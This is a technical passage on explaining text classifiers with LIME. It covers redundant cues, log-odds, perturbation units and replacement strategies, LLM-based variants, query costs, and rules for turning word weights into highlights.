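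Submodular pick chooses documents whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. It first gives each word an overall importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all documents. It then repeatedly adds the document whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. In all four versions of the experiment, most workers chose the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents.

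In another experiment, workers improved the original classifier without knowing that the new web pages existed. Ten workers each looked at ten documents with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues removed those words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. They showed each classifier to five new workers, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random documents. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Over those three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random documents. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of the 200 words, so they largely agreed about which words were irrelevant.

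These experiments are good evidence that highlights help people find faults in a classifier, but the faults were easy to spot. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. Eberle and colleagues describe a subtler case. In their training data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. Gendered words appeared among the classifiers' five highest-scoring words, but people marked none. A reader might dismiss a highlighted "she" as harmless.

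Current datasets still have similar problems. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) uses a popular collection in which every true article comes from Reuters and every false one from sites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the Reuters house style, and one of the paper's example articles still contains the word "reuters". Testing on true articles from other publishers would show how much the classifier depends on that style.

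When a classifier relies on misleading words, a faithful LIME explanation highlights those words. More samples or a different kernel won't help, because the explanation already matches the classifier's behaviour. The developer has to change the training data and retrain, and looking at the highlights is one of the best ways to find out what to change. Hiding a misleading word such as "Posting" from the reader is a weaker fix, partly because the word can also lower the weights of good ones.

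### Redundant cues

Take the message "please reimburse, refund overdue" and a classifier that returns 1 if a text contains "refund" or "reimburse" and 0 otherwise. Either word is enough. LIME finds both because it deletes several words at once, but it gives each a low weight. The reason follows from the linearity that Mardaoui and Garreau proved. The rule can be written as

f = [refund] + [reimburse] − [refund][reimburse]

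The last term prevents the classifier from counting a text with both words twice. Each single-word term gives its own word a weight of exactly 1 and all other words 0. For a product of two words in a four-word text, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula with the default kernel gives 0.64 to each word in the product and −0.08 to each of the others. Subtracting the product from the single-word terms therefore gives:

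- "refund" and "reimburse": 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 each
- "please" and "overdue": 0 − (−0.08) = 0.08 each

The two cues have a combined weight of only 0.72, whereas a single sufficient word would have a weight of 1. Words that don't affect the classifier's output also get some positive weight. The surrogate predicts 1.23 for the full message, which is impossible for a probability.

The effect grows with the number of interchangeable words. In a long text, two such words get about 0.37 each and three get about 0.17 each. With a threshold of 0.20, if someone asks for their money back in three different ways, none of the three words would be highlighted. Ranking the words and highlighting the top few avoids this, because all three still rank above the words the classifier doesn't use.

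A misleading word can also reduce the weight LIME gives to a good one. Suppose that either "Posting" or "atheist" is enough for the newsgroup classifier to assign the label. If the developer only stops displaying "Posting", the weight of "atheist" stays reduced. It can rise to 1 if the developer removes "Posting" from the training data and the retrained classifier relies on "atheist" alone.

Other methods may highlight only one of the two cues. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the prediction. One method, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to highlight only one patch. That might suit a reader who wants a quick justification for the label, but someone looking for every mention of a refund needs both words. But a method that highlights both cues isn't necessarily better, because some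 methods in the test also highlighted parts of the image that had no effect on the prediction.

### Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities

Redundancy also explains why the weight of "coughing" in the clinic example falls from 0.45 against "stomach bug" to 0.19 against "billing", although the word is stronger evidence against "billing". Against "billing", either "coughing" or "fever" alone gives a probability of about 0.98, and both together give 0.9996. The probability is saturated, so close to 1 that more evidence can hardly raise it.

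The usual remedy is to have LIME explain the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit, instead of the probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives an example with two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The developer can convert the probabilities before passing them to LIME. The log-odds are infinite when p is 0 or 1, so Delaunay first limits p to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which keeps the log-odds between about −9.2 and 9.2.

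A naive Bayes classifier multiplies odds, so its log-odds are a sum with one term per word, and LIME's linear formula can reproduce them exactly:

| Word | Probability, against billing | Log-odds, against billing | Log-odds, against stomach bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| coughing | 0.19 | 4.09 | 3.00 |
| fever | 0.18 | 3.69 | 0.00 |
| since | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The spurious weights of "since" and "Tuesday" disappear, and "coughing" now has a higher weight against "billing" than against "stomach bug", as it should. Any threshold on the weights has to change, because they are no longer differences in probability.

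Log-odds help less with real classifiers. Delaunay tested them on seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, using KernelSHAP, which also fits a linear formula to texts with deleted words but weights the samples differently from LIME. On natural text, log-odds gave no consistent improvement. On artificial rules, they recovered redundant cues more reliably when the probabilities were saturated, but did worse than probabilities on rules that require two words together. Log-odds also magnify differences near zero, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, even though the classifier rejects the class at both 0.0001 and 0.001. They can't help with a strict rule like the one for "refund", whose output is the same with one cue as with two. Log-odds are worth trying when most predictions are above about 0.95 and the highlights miss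 obvious synonyms, but the results on natural text don't justify making them the default.

Neural classifiers also have raw class scores, which a function called softmax converts to probabilities. Some methods use these scores to avoid saturation, which is recommended for DeepLIFT according to *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). However, softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same amount to every class changes no probability. If a network added 5 to all its scores whenever a text contained "Tuesday", an explanation of the raw scores would give the word a weight of 5 for every class, even though the addition changed no prediction. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made an equivalent change to an image classifier. The explanations based on raw scores moved to the upper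 left corner of every picture they show, while the predictions stayed the same. Log-odds computed from the probabilities avoid this problem.

### How the type of classifier and its training matter

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of highlights, because an accurate classifier can rely on the wrong words. The newsgroup case is extreme, but the same holds for ordinary neural classifiers. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four sizes of the language model DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI), and answering common-sense questions (CoS-e). The researchers measured how well LIME's highlights agreed with people's by dividing the number of words highlighted by both by the number highlighted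 by either.

| Model size | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI agreement | CoS-e accuracy | CoS-e agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.282 | 33.1% | 0.233 |
| Small | 92.2% | 0.259 | 33.6% | 0.231 |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.254 | 35.9% | 0.235 |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.256 | 37.8% | 0.230 |

Larger models were more accurate, but their highlights didn't agree with people's any better. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the largest model's probability the most, which suggests that LIME was still finding words that mattered to it. Heyen and colleagues suspect that LIME's explanations don't match the larger models' actual reasoning. The larger models may just as easily have become more accurate by using words that people don't mark. The test used too few examples to settle this, only 100 per dataset, and the accuracies were close together, especially on e-SNLI. In Ozyegen and colleagues'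 test on medical messages, the better classifier gave worse highlights.

How a classifier is trained can change the highlights while its accuracy stays almost constant. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "her". The classifier has to identify the version, so only the gendered words can be correct highlights. They adapted the language model BERT to this task in several ways and measured how much of the total weight fell on the correct words.

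When all the gendered words in a sentence changed, every adapted BERT model reached between 98.7% and 99.8% accuracy, but the quality of their highlights differed. Updating the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and the final layer gave better highlights than updating only the final layer or, as is common, the whole network. Wilming and colleagues attribute the difference to gender stereotypes that BERT had learned from its original training texts. A small network trained only on these sentences gave better highlights with almost every explanation method.

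LIME was among the three best explanation methods for BERT. However, no method outperformed a simple baseline that ignores the classifier and scores each word by how strongly its TF-IDF varies with the label. The task suits this baseline because individual words identify the class almost perfectly, but the same is true of many practical labels. A developer should therefore compare a large pretrained model with something simpler before committing to its extra queries.

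The architecture also affects how many words a prediction depends on. Siwek and colleagues trained two networks on the fake-news articles: an LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries information forward, and a convolutional network, which looks for short phrases. They removed LIME's top-ranked words one by one until the predicted label changed, which took about ten words for the LSTM and five for the convolutional network. They warn against comparing such scores between architectures, because the scores depend on the classifier as well as on the explanation. The gap still suggests that the convolutional network relied on fewer words, which is convenient for a highlighter that can mark only a few.

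Resck and colleagues found that training on human-marked passages can improve the highlights slightly, but this requires the marks that this approach is meant to avoid. It takes less effort to have a future reader mark a few dozen documents and then compare those marks with the highlights from several reasonably accurate classifiers. Some of the documents should come from a source that the training data doesn't cover, so that a classifier can't score best by relying on a source-specific word like "Posting".

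## Choosing the units of text and how to remove them

Before LIME perturbs a text, the developer has to decide which pieces it can remove and what to put in their place. By default, the package removes whole words and puts nothing in the gaps. Both choices affect the highlights, and the defaults don't suit every classifier.

### Words, phrases or sentences

A unit is a piece of text that LIME keeps or removes as a whole and gives a single weight. The table shows some ways to divide the message "Chest pain since Monday. No pain at night."

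| Unit | Number of units | Message after removing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Word, all occurrences | 7 | Chest since Monday. No at night. |
| Word, single occurrence | 8 | Chest pain since Monday. No at night. |
| Phrase | 4 | Chest pain since Monday. At night. |
| Sentence | 2 | Chest pain since Monday. |
| Character | 42 | Chest pan since Monday. No pain at night. |

With the default setting, both occurrences of "pain" get the same weight and colour. This loses no information if the classifier only counts words, because it can't tell the occurrences apart. A neural classifier might treat "pain" after "No" as evidence against "urgent", and the highlighting could show that only if each occurrence were a separate unit. The LIME package's documentation recommends separate units only for classifiers that use word order.

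Neural language models divide text into tokens, which can be shorter than words. ferret, a Python library for explaining such models, uses tokens as units. A tokenizer might split "ibuprofen" into three tokens, and LIME may give each a different weight, so a highlighter has to combine the weights before it can colour the word. More units also require more samples. ferret's default number of samples is the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000, so a text of 20 tokens gets 400 samples and a text of 71 or more gets 5,000.

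Using characters as units takes even more computation. A tutorial for *TextExplainer* in ELI5, another Python library, explains a newsgroup classifier that uses sequences of four or five characters. With words as units, the surrogate predicted the same class as the classifier for 92% of perturbed texts, with texts closer to the original given more weight. With characters and the same 5,000 samples, agreement fell to 56%. It rose to 86% with 50,000 samples, but explaining that one post took longer than training the classifier. The character version did show that only the first part of "medication" mattered, which removing whole words can't reveal. The 92% agreement doesn't prove that words were the right unit, because every text in that test had whole words removed.

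Larger units require fewer model queries and can capture words that work together. If three words add 0.30 only in combination, a unit containing all three gets the full 0.30, instead of about 0.13 for each word. Larger units can also make it practical to query every combination in a long text, which avoids random variation between runs. Ten sentences, for example, have 1,024 combinations.

But a large unit can hide the word that matters. In the earlier message "Sent via app: coughing badly since Tuesday", a sentence-level explanation would highlight the whole message, so a reader couldn't tell that the classifier relied on "app".

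### Evidence from document images

The best recent evidence that the choice of units changes an explanation comes from scanned pages. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained an image classifier's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. LIME for images usually groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, using algorithms such as Quickshift and SLIC. The researchers compared these groups with boxes around printed text and with regular grids.

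| Units | Consistency between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 |

Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same page. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blank page, restores the units from most to least important and averages the classifier's score along the way. A high insertion score means the top-ranked units are enough to produce the prediction. Consistency was highest with the coarse grid and fell as the grid became finer, because LIME had more weights to estimate. The text boxes did better than the coarse grid on insertion, so stable explanations aren't necessarily the most accurate.

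Many of these pages carry identification codes that reveal their class. In a sample of 60 pages, the code ranked first on 15 when the units were text boxes. With SLIC, it ranked in the top five on only five of those 15 pages and averaged about 39th on the other ten. SLIC had merged the code with the surrounding background. The study tested one network on images, so its numbers don't carry over to text, but treating a whole sentence as one unit can obscure a telltale word in the same way.

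One compromise is to start with large units and divide only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this with paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The paper suggests about ten perturbed texts per unit, and its method changes only a few units at a time. For a document with 20 sentences of 20 different words each, explaining all 400 words would require 4,000 queries. Explaining the sentences first takes 200 queries. Dividing the top two into words leaves 58 units (18 sentences and 40 words), which take another 580 queries, for a total of 780.

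The risk of this saving is that a sentence such as "The food was superb but the waiter insulted us" may get a weight near zero because its two halves cancel out, and the program would then never examine its words. Changing only a few units can also produce too little variation to train the surrogate well. When ELI5's tutorial limited changes to three characters, the surrogate nearly always predicted the right class but estimated the probabilities badly, because almost all the perturbed texts belonged to the same class.

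### Why broken text can mislead a neural classifier

Deleting random words produces text that nobody would write. One of ELI5's perturbed posts begins "As my kidney , isn' any". The broken grammar doesn't affect a TF-IDF classifier that only counts single words. If the classifier also counts pairs of words, deletion can create false evidence. For example, removing "very" from "not very good" produces the pair "not good" unless a placeholder fills the gap.

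Neural classifiers are more vulnerable because they process the whole sequence and are usually trained only on complete texts. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on BERT classifiers for three tasks. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that loss is legitimate, since a review without "terrible" contains less evidence that it is negative. The rest may come from the classifier handling incomplete text poorly, and LIME's regression can't separate the two.

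*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this matters. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment and explains its predictions by replacing each word with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's score for an input containing only the mask token. That input never appeared in the training data, so its score depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. The highlights would partly reflect these accidents, although readers expect them to show what the classifier learned from data.

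To find the least disruptive way to remove words, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways. Accuracy held up best when they used the mask token or made the network ignore the removed tokens. On film-review sentences, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than ignoring the tokens did. Accuracy with substitutes written by a language model was often more than ten points lower than with the best method. But even a fluent substitute can change the meaning of the text, in which case the classifier should change its answer, so accuracy is a poor measure of how unnatural substituted text is to a classifier.

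Their main remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts too. For each training text, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the same document label. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points on incomplete texts and fell by only 0.7 points on average on complete texts. The removal methods also became almost equally good. This training requires no span annotations, so it suits a developer who has only document labels.

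If retraining isn't possible, the mask token is the safer choice for a BERT-style classifier. The LIME package doesn't use it by default. When each occurrence of a word is a separate unit, the package replaces removed words with "UNKWORDZ", which a neural classifier has probably never seen. The developer can set a different placeholder, and the ferret library replaces "UNKWORDZ" with the model's mask token.

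### Filling the gaps with plausible words

Another option is to let a language model fill the gaps, so that the classifier always receives normal text. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill every gap that LIME made with its most likely word. When they deleted the top-ranked words from the training data and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell slightly further than with standard LIME, which suggests that the new ranking found more informative words. But agreement with human marks was slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568 for standard LIME.

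One problem is that the language model often puts back the word that was removed. In "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts the missing "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. A related method that replaces one word at a time therefore gives "hot" a weight near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues confirmed this by randomising the classifier's final layer, which left the weight unchanged. LIME counts a restored word as removed even though it is still in the classifier's input. If a word adds 0.40 to the classifier's probability and the language model restores it 60% of the time, its weight falls to about 0.16, assuming the other substitutes are neutral.

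### LIME-LLM

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give a large language model more specific instructions. For each text, the method works as follows:

1. Choose 20 sets of words to replace. The choice favours words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words.
2. Ask the language model for one variant per set, all in a single prompt. It must copy the other words exactly.
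3. In ten variants, have it fill the gaps so that the text keeps its predicted class. In the other ten, have it push the text towards a different class. The prompt forbids synonyms for important words here, because a model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great".
4. Run the classifier on all 20 variants.
5. Weight each variant by its similarity to the original, averaging a measure of shared words and a measure of similar meaning.
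6. Fit a linear formula as in standard LIME, with 0 for a word that the language model replaced.

For the negative review "a dull plot, fine acting", the model might replace "dull plot" with "weak script" in one variant and "clever script" in another. If the "clever script" variant lowers the score for "negative", the regression splits the effect between "dull" and "plot", because its input records only that both words changed. Separating their effects requires variants that replace only one of them. With 20 variants and sentences of about 20 words, there are about as many unknown weights as scores, so the result depends heavily on which words the method replaced.

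Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers for sentiment (SST-2), abusive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), using 50 texts from each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly. They compared it with methods including standard LIME, Partition SHAP (which divides the score among groups of neighbouring words) and Integrated Gradients (which needs access to the network's internals). The table gives ROC-AUC.

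| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM improves on standard LIME's ROC-AUC by 34%, 87% and 135%. This score measures plausibility because it compares each ranking with words that people marked, although the paper calls the gains an improvement in fidelity.

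The two larger gains also depend on a very weak baseline, because standard LIME did worse than chance (0.5) on HateXplain and CoLA. Reversing its rankings would give 0.664 and 0.745, both better than LIME-LLM. Broken text could make a ranking noisy, but it doesn't readily explain a ranking that is consistently backwards.

One possible cause is that the baseline explained the wrong class. The LIME package explains class 1 unless the user asks for another. In CoLA, class 1 means "acceptable", but the test used only unacceptable sentences. On SST-2, half of the texts were positive and half negative, so the same mistake would produce a score near 0.5, as in the table. This is a guess, but the reported settings are also odd. The paper gives the default kernel width as 0.75, which is part of the package's default for tables, but the default for text is 25. With a width of 0.75, a perturbed copy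 of a 20-word sentence would get a sample weight of 0.003 if it were missing one word, and practically zero if it were missing two.

Integrated Gradients is a more informative comparison. LIME-LLM had a higher ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but by only 0.016 on SST-2. By PR-AUC, which better reflects what a reader sees, Integrated Gradients was ahead on SST-2 (0.483 to 0.425) and HateXplain (0.491 to 0.485), and LIME-LLM on CoLA (0.457 to 0.402). LIME-LLM is therefore competitive with a good method that needs access to the model's internals, which makes it useful to developers who lack that access. The test doesn't show that LIME-LLM more than doubles the quality of LIME's highlights.

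### LLiMe

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model but lets it introduce words that weren't in the original text. The method makes sure that the variants cover all the classes. Besides explaining the prediction, LLiMe suggests edits that would change it, which word weights can't do.

Mihaila and colleagues object that free rewriting changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the regression can't separate their effects. LLiMe scored low in their test, which is consistent with this objection, but they also developed a competing method. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase abuse. Its score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence about the method, but the failures would be a serious problem for anyone moderating comments.

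### Does the language model add its own assumptions?

If a language model writes the variants, the highlights may partly reflect which words the language model treats as important. This concern applies especially to LIME-LLM, because it favors replacing words that already seem important and gives the language model a target class.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 to all ten variants that should keep the class and 0.10 to all ten that should change it. If the method replaces a word in eight of the class-changing variants and two of the class-keeping ones, the average score is 0.26 without the word and 0.74 with it. The word appears to raise the score by 0.48, even if other replacements caused the whole change. The regression can correct this only if the method often replaced the word and those other words separately.

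The experiments also suggest that the choice of language model matters. When Mihaila and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same classifiers, ROC-AUC fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.627 to 0.550 on HateXplain. The researchers had also refined their prompts using marked words, some marked by people and some by a language model, so the tested version didn't rely on document labels alone. According to an appendix, the human annotators for SST-2 and CoLA verified marks that a language model had generated. Such marks could favour a method that tends to choose the same words as that model.

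LIME-LLM's weights still depend on the classifier's scores, and they are all zero if no replacement changes those scores. Deletion, in turn, assumes that a gap is neutral, which is doubtful for neural classifiers. A developer can test for the language model's influence by repeating some explanations with a second language model, and with a classifier whose final layer is random. Highlights that stay the same with the random classifier can't be showing what the real one learned.

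### What the queries cost

At default settings, LIME queries the classifier 5,000 times per document. Explaining several classes takes no more queries than explaining one, because each query returns the probabilities for all of them. If a small neural classifier processes 500 short texts a second, one document takes 10 seconds and 10,000 documents take about 28 hours.

LIME can be expensive when the classifier is a large model behind a paid interface. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 texts with 1,000 samples each would cost over USD 100 with GPT-4o, or about USD 2 per text. At that rate, 5,000 samples would cost about USD 10 per document, or USD 100,000 for 10,000 documents. GPT-4o is an old model and prices vary widely, but 5,000 samples still means paying for 5,000 queries per document.

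The table compares the options for one document, assuming the small classifier processes 500 texts a second and the paid one costs USD 0.002 per query. The LIME-LLM figures use the reported average of 844 input and 1,806 output tokens, at GPT-4o's listed prices of USD 2.50 per million input tokens and USD 10 per million output tokens.

| Method | Classifier queries | Small classifier | Paid classifier |
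|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 10 seconds | USD 10 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 2 seconds | USD 2 |
| 20 sentences, 10 samples each | 200 | 0.4 seconds | USD 0.40 |
| LIME-LLM | 20, plus one call to write the variants | 23 seconds and USD 0.02 | USD 0.06 |

LIME-LLM saves money when classifier queries are expensive, but for a small classifier it adds a fee and more than doubles the time. LLiMe made 3,550 calls to its language model for the 150 test texts, about 24 per text, and took 11 hours in total, compared with 58 minutes for LIME-LLM.

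Liu and colleagues reduce the cost of LIME by explaining a cheaper model in place of the expensive one. They first check, on a sample of texts, that the cheaper model's explanations fit the expensive model at least 90% as well as the expensive model's own explanations do. They then use the cheaper model's explanations only for texts on which both models give the same answer. For GPT-4o, this cut the cost by an average factor of 8.7 on sentiment but only 3.4 on exam questions.

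An organisation with labelled documents can often avoid these fees by training a small classifier. If it prefers the large model's judgments, it can pay for one label per document and train the small classifier on those labels. The highlights then explain the small classifier, which may use different words from the large model even when the two agree on the label.

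## Turning word weights into highlighted passages

LIME returns a signed weight for each word, but highlighting text means deciding whether to colour each character. That takes several small decisions, each of which can change what the reader sees. The short message "chest pain since Monday" can illustrate all of them. For the class "urgent", LIME's weights were 0.692 for "pain", 0.192 for "chest" and −0.023 each for "since" and "Monday".

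### The class and the sign

In the LIME package, the function that computes the explanation and the one that lists its words both default to class 1, so the developer has to specify the class in each. If the clinic's classifier numbers "urgent" as 0 and "not urgent" as 1, the defaults flip every sign, and a program that keeps positive weights would highlight "since Monday" but not "chest pain".

Words with negative weights count against the class. An auditor may want to see them in a second colour, but someone looking for the urgent part of a message doesn't need them. Small negative weights, like those of "since" and "Monday", can also be side effects of the linear formula. A highlighter for readers should therefore drop negative weights before it selects anything. The package's image version has an option for this, but the documentation lists none for text, so the developer has to write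 the filter. Requesting weights for all the words instead of the default ten also helps.

### Rules for selecting words

The table applies common rules to the message. The rules based on a share of the total ignore negative weights, so "pain" has 78% of the total and "chest" has 22%.

| Rule | Setting | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Top K by absolute weight | K = 3 | chest, pain, and either since or Monday |
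| Top K among positive weights | K = 3 | chest, pain |
| Fixed threshold | 0.005 | chest, pain |
| Threshold on rescaled weights | 0.5 | pain |
| Share of total weight | 70% | pain |
| Share of total weight | 90% | chest, pain |
| Standard deviations above the mean | 1 | pain |

The simplest rule is to highlight the top K words. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) justifies this rule on the grounds that people often focus on a few causes of an event instead of the complete cause. But a fixed number of words can cover most of a short message and very little of a long letter, so some researchers highlight a percentage of the text instead.

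A fixed threshold of 0.005 corresponds to half a percentage point of probability. In this message, it removes only the negative words.

Rescaling divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, here 0.838. The results are 0.83 for "pain", 0.23 for "chest" and −0.03 for each of the others, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only "pain". Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, marked toxic words in online comments using SHAP, a method related to LIME, and got better results overall with rescaled scores than with raw ones. Rescaling can go wrong when positive and negative weights nearly cancel out. Weights of 0.30 and −0.28 become 15 and −14, and weights of −0.30 and 0.28 also become 15 and −14, which reverses their signs. Dropping the negative weights first avoids both problems.

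The share rule adds words from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total weight. It marks few words when one has most of the weight and more when the weight is spread out. The last rule in the table comes from *Ask a Local* (2025), which looks for false statements in language models' answers. This rule selects words that score at least a set number of standard deviations above the answer's mean.

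*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses the classifier's output to choose how many words to highlight in each text. The method masks the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and measures how much the output changes each time. It highlights the set of words whose masking caused the largest change. In the example, masking "pain" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, and also masking "chest" changes nothing. If ties go to the shorter highlight, the method marks only "pain".

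They tested this on four datasets with several ways of ranking words, including LIME. Highlights shrank from a fixed 20% of the text to about 15% or 16% on three datasets, and from 10% to 7% on medical abstracts. With LIME's ranking, deleting the shorter highlights affected the prediction about as much as deleting the longer ones, but on three of the four datasets the shorter highlights alone were less able to produce the prediction. The method needs one query per candidate length, although trying lengths in steps of 2% of the text made it about seven times faster on long texts. The developer still has to choose the upper limit.

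### Why one threshold does not fit every text or classifier

A threshold that works on short messages may highlight nothing in a long letter. With a linear TF-IDF classifier, for example, LIME's weights depend on the words' TF-IDF scores, which shrink as the text grows because their squares add up to 1. If all the words in a document have equal scores, each score is 0.20 with 25 distinct words and 0.05 with 400. A word with the same coefficient therefore gets a quarter of the weight in the longer document. Mardaoui and Garreau consider it desirable for an explanation to take TF-IDF into account, but the dependence on document length makes a fixed threshold hard to set.

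Rescaling the weights doesn't remove the effect of document length. Weights that add up to 1 average 0.25 in a four-word message and 0.01 in a document with 100 distinct words. A threshold of 0.20 is below average in the message and 20 times the average in the document.

Classifiers also differ in how widely their probabilities vary. Suppose a more cautious classifier always returns 0.40 plus a fifth of the first classifier's probability. It ranks every text in the same order, but its LIME weights are a fifth as large: 0.138 for "pain" and 0.038 for "chest". A threshold of 0.05 keeps both words for the first classifier but only "pain" for the cautious one. Rescaling does fix this, because dividing by the sum cancels the common factor.

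A single threshold on word weights can't correct for a classifier that relies on more words. Ozyegen and colleagues noticed that an LSTM spread its weight over more words than simpler classifiers did. They also found that the same threshold could give very different precision and recall on different models, and they picked a threshold for each model by hand.

### From words to passages

After selecting the words to highlight, the program has to locate them in the text. For "Chest pain since Monday. No pain at night.", the LIME package can return "pain_6-28", which means that "pain" starts at characters 6 and 28, counting from zero.

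These positions refer to the text that LIME received. If the developer removes web addresses or line breaks first, the later positions shift and the wrong letters are highlighted. Ozyegen and colleagues used a reversible tokenizer and wrote extra code to map highlights back to the original messages. It is often simpler to give LIME the raw text and clean it inside the function that queries the classifier.

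The package also splits text at hyphens and apostrophes by default, so it treats "COVID-19" as two words and may highlight only one. Classifiers that use tokens shorter than words cause a similar problem. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) found that 10% of one explanation method's errors and 16% of another's involved marking only part of a word, such as "stupid" in "stupidity". Neither method was LIME. Extending every highlight to the whole word prevents most of these errors.

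The usual way to form passages is to merge any two highlighted words that are at most n characters apart. Only a space separates "chest" from "pain", so n = 1 merges them into "chest pain". If LIME selects "shortness" and "breath" in "shortness of breath", merging them requires n = 4. The merged passage includes "of", which the reader probably wants, but n = 4 can also merge unrelated words.

Joining highlighted words into continuous passages has little effect on measured accuracy. Pluciński and Klimczak found that spaces made up 9.54% of what annotators had marked as toxic. Filling one-character gaps raised the F1 of a classifier trained on marked passages from 0.6720 to 0.6735, while filling gaps of up to two characters gave 0.6730. The better reason to join words is that a continuous passage looks tidier than separate blocks of colour.

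Another option is to select the K adjacent words with the highest total weight. With K = 2, this also selects "chest pain". Chrysostomou and Aletras compared such passages with separate words, using the best-performing ranking method for each. On three of four datasets, the passages alone were better at reproducing the prediction (sufficiency), but deleting them affected the prediction less. The difference in sufficiency was largest on medical abstracts, where passages scored 0.85 and separate words 0.43. A passage preserves the context around a word but misses evidence elsewhere in the text.

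In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) argue that LIME's results are often hard to interpret because it evaluates tokens one at a time. They train a second network to mark the input with values from 0 to 1, with a penalty whenever neighbouring values differ. On DNA sequences with these marks applied, the classifier identified the broad type of organism with 98.39% accuracy. Rounding the marks to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy to 76.42%. Text may behave differently, but yes-or-no highlighting can discard information that the classifier uses.

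### When to highlight nothing

Suppose a patient asks "What time do you open on Monday?" and the classifier gives "urgent" a probability of 0.02. LIME might give "open" a weight of 0.004, "Monday" 0.001 and the other words zero. After rescaling, "open" has a weight of 0.80, above a threshold of 0.5, so the program highlights it as urgent.

Top K and the share rule mark something in any text that has a positive weight. A threshold on rescaled weights leaves a text unmarked only if no word has a large enough share. In a text with d distinct words, the largest rescaled weight is at least 1/d, so any threshold below 1/d marks at least one word. Rescaling removes information about how strong the evidence is, so these rules measure only how concentrated it is.

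The remedy is to run the classifier first and highlight passages only in the texts it assigns to the class. Schouten and colleagues tested this with LIME on two collections of online comments, HateXplain and data from the SemEval-2021 competition. The table shows the share of non-toxic texts that the program correctly left unmarked.

| Method | HateXplain | SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuned on toxic texts | 0.3% | 52.0% |
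| Threshold tuned on toxic and non-toxic texts | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Classifier decides first | 81.3% | 94.6% |

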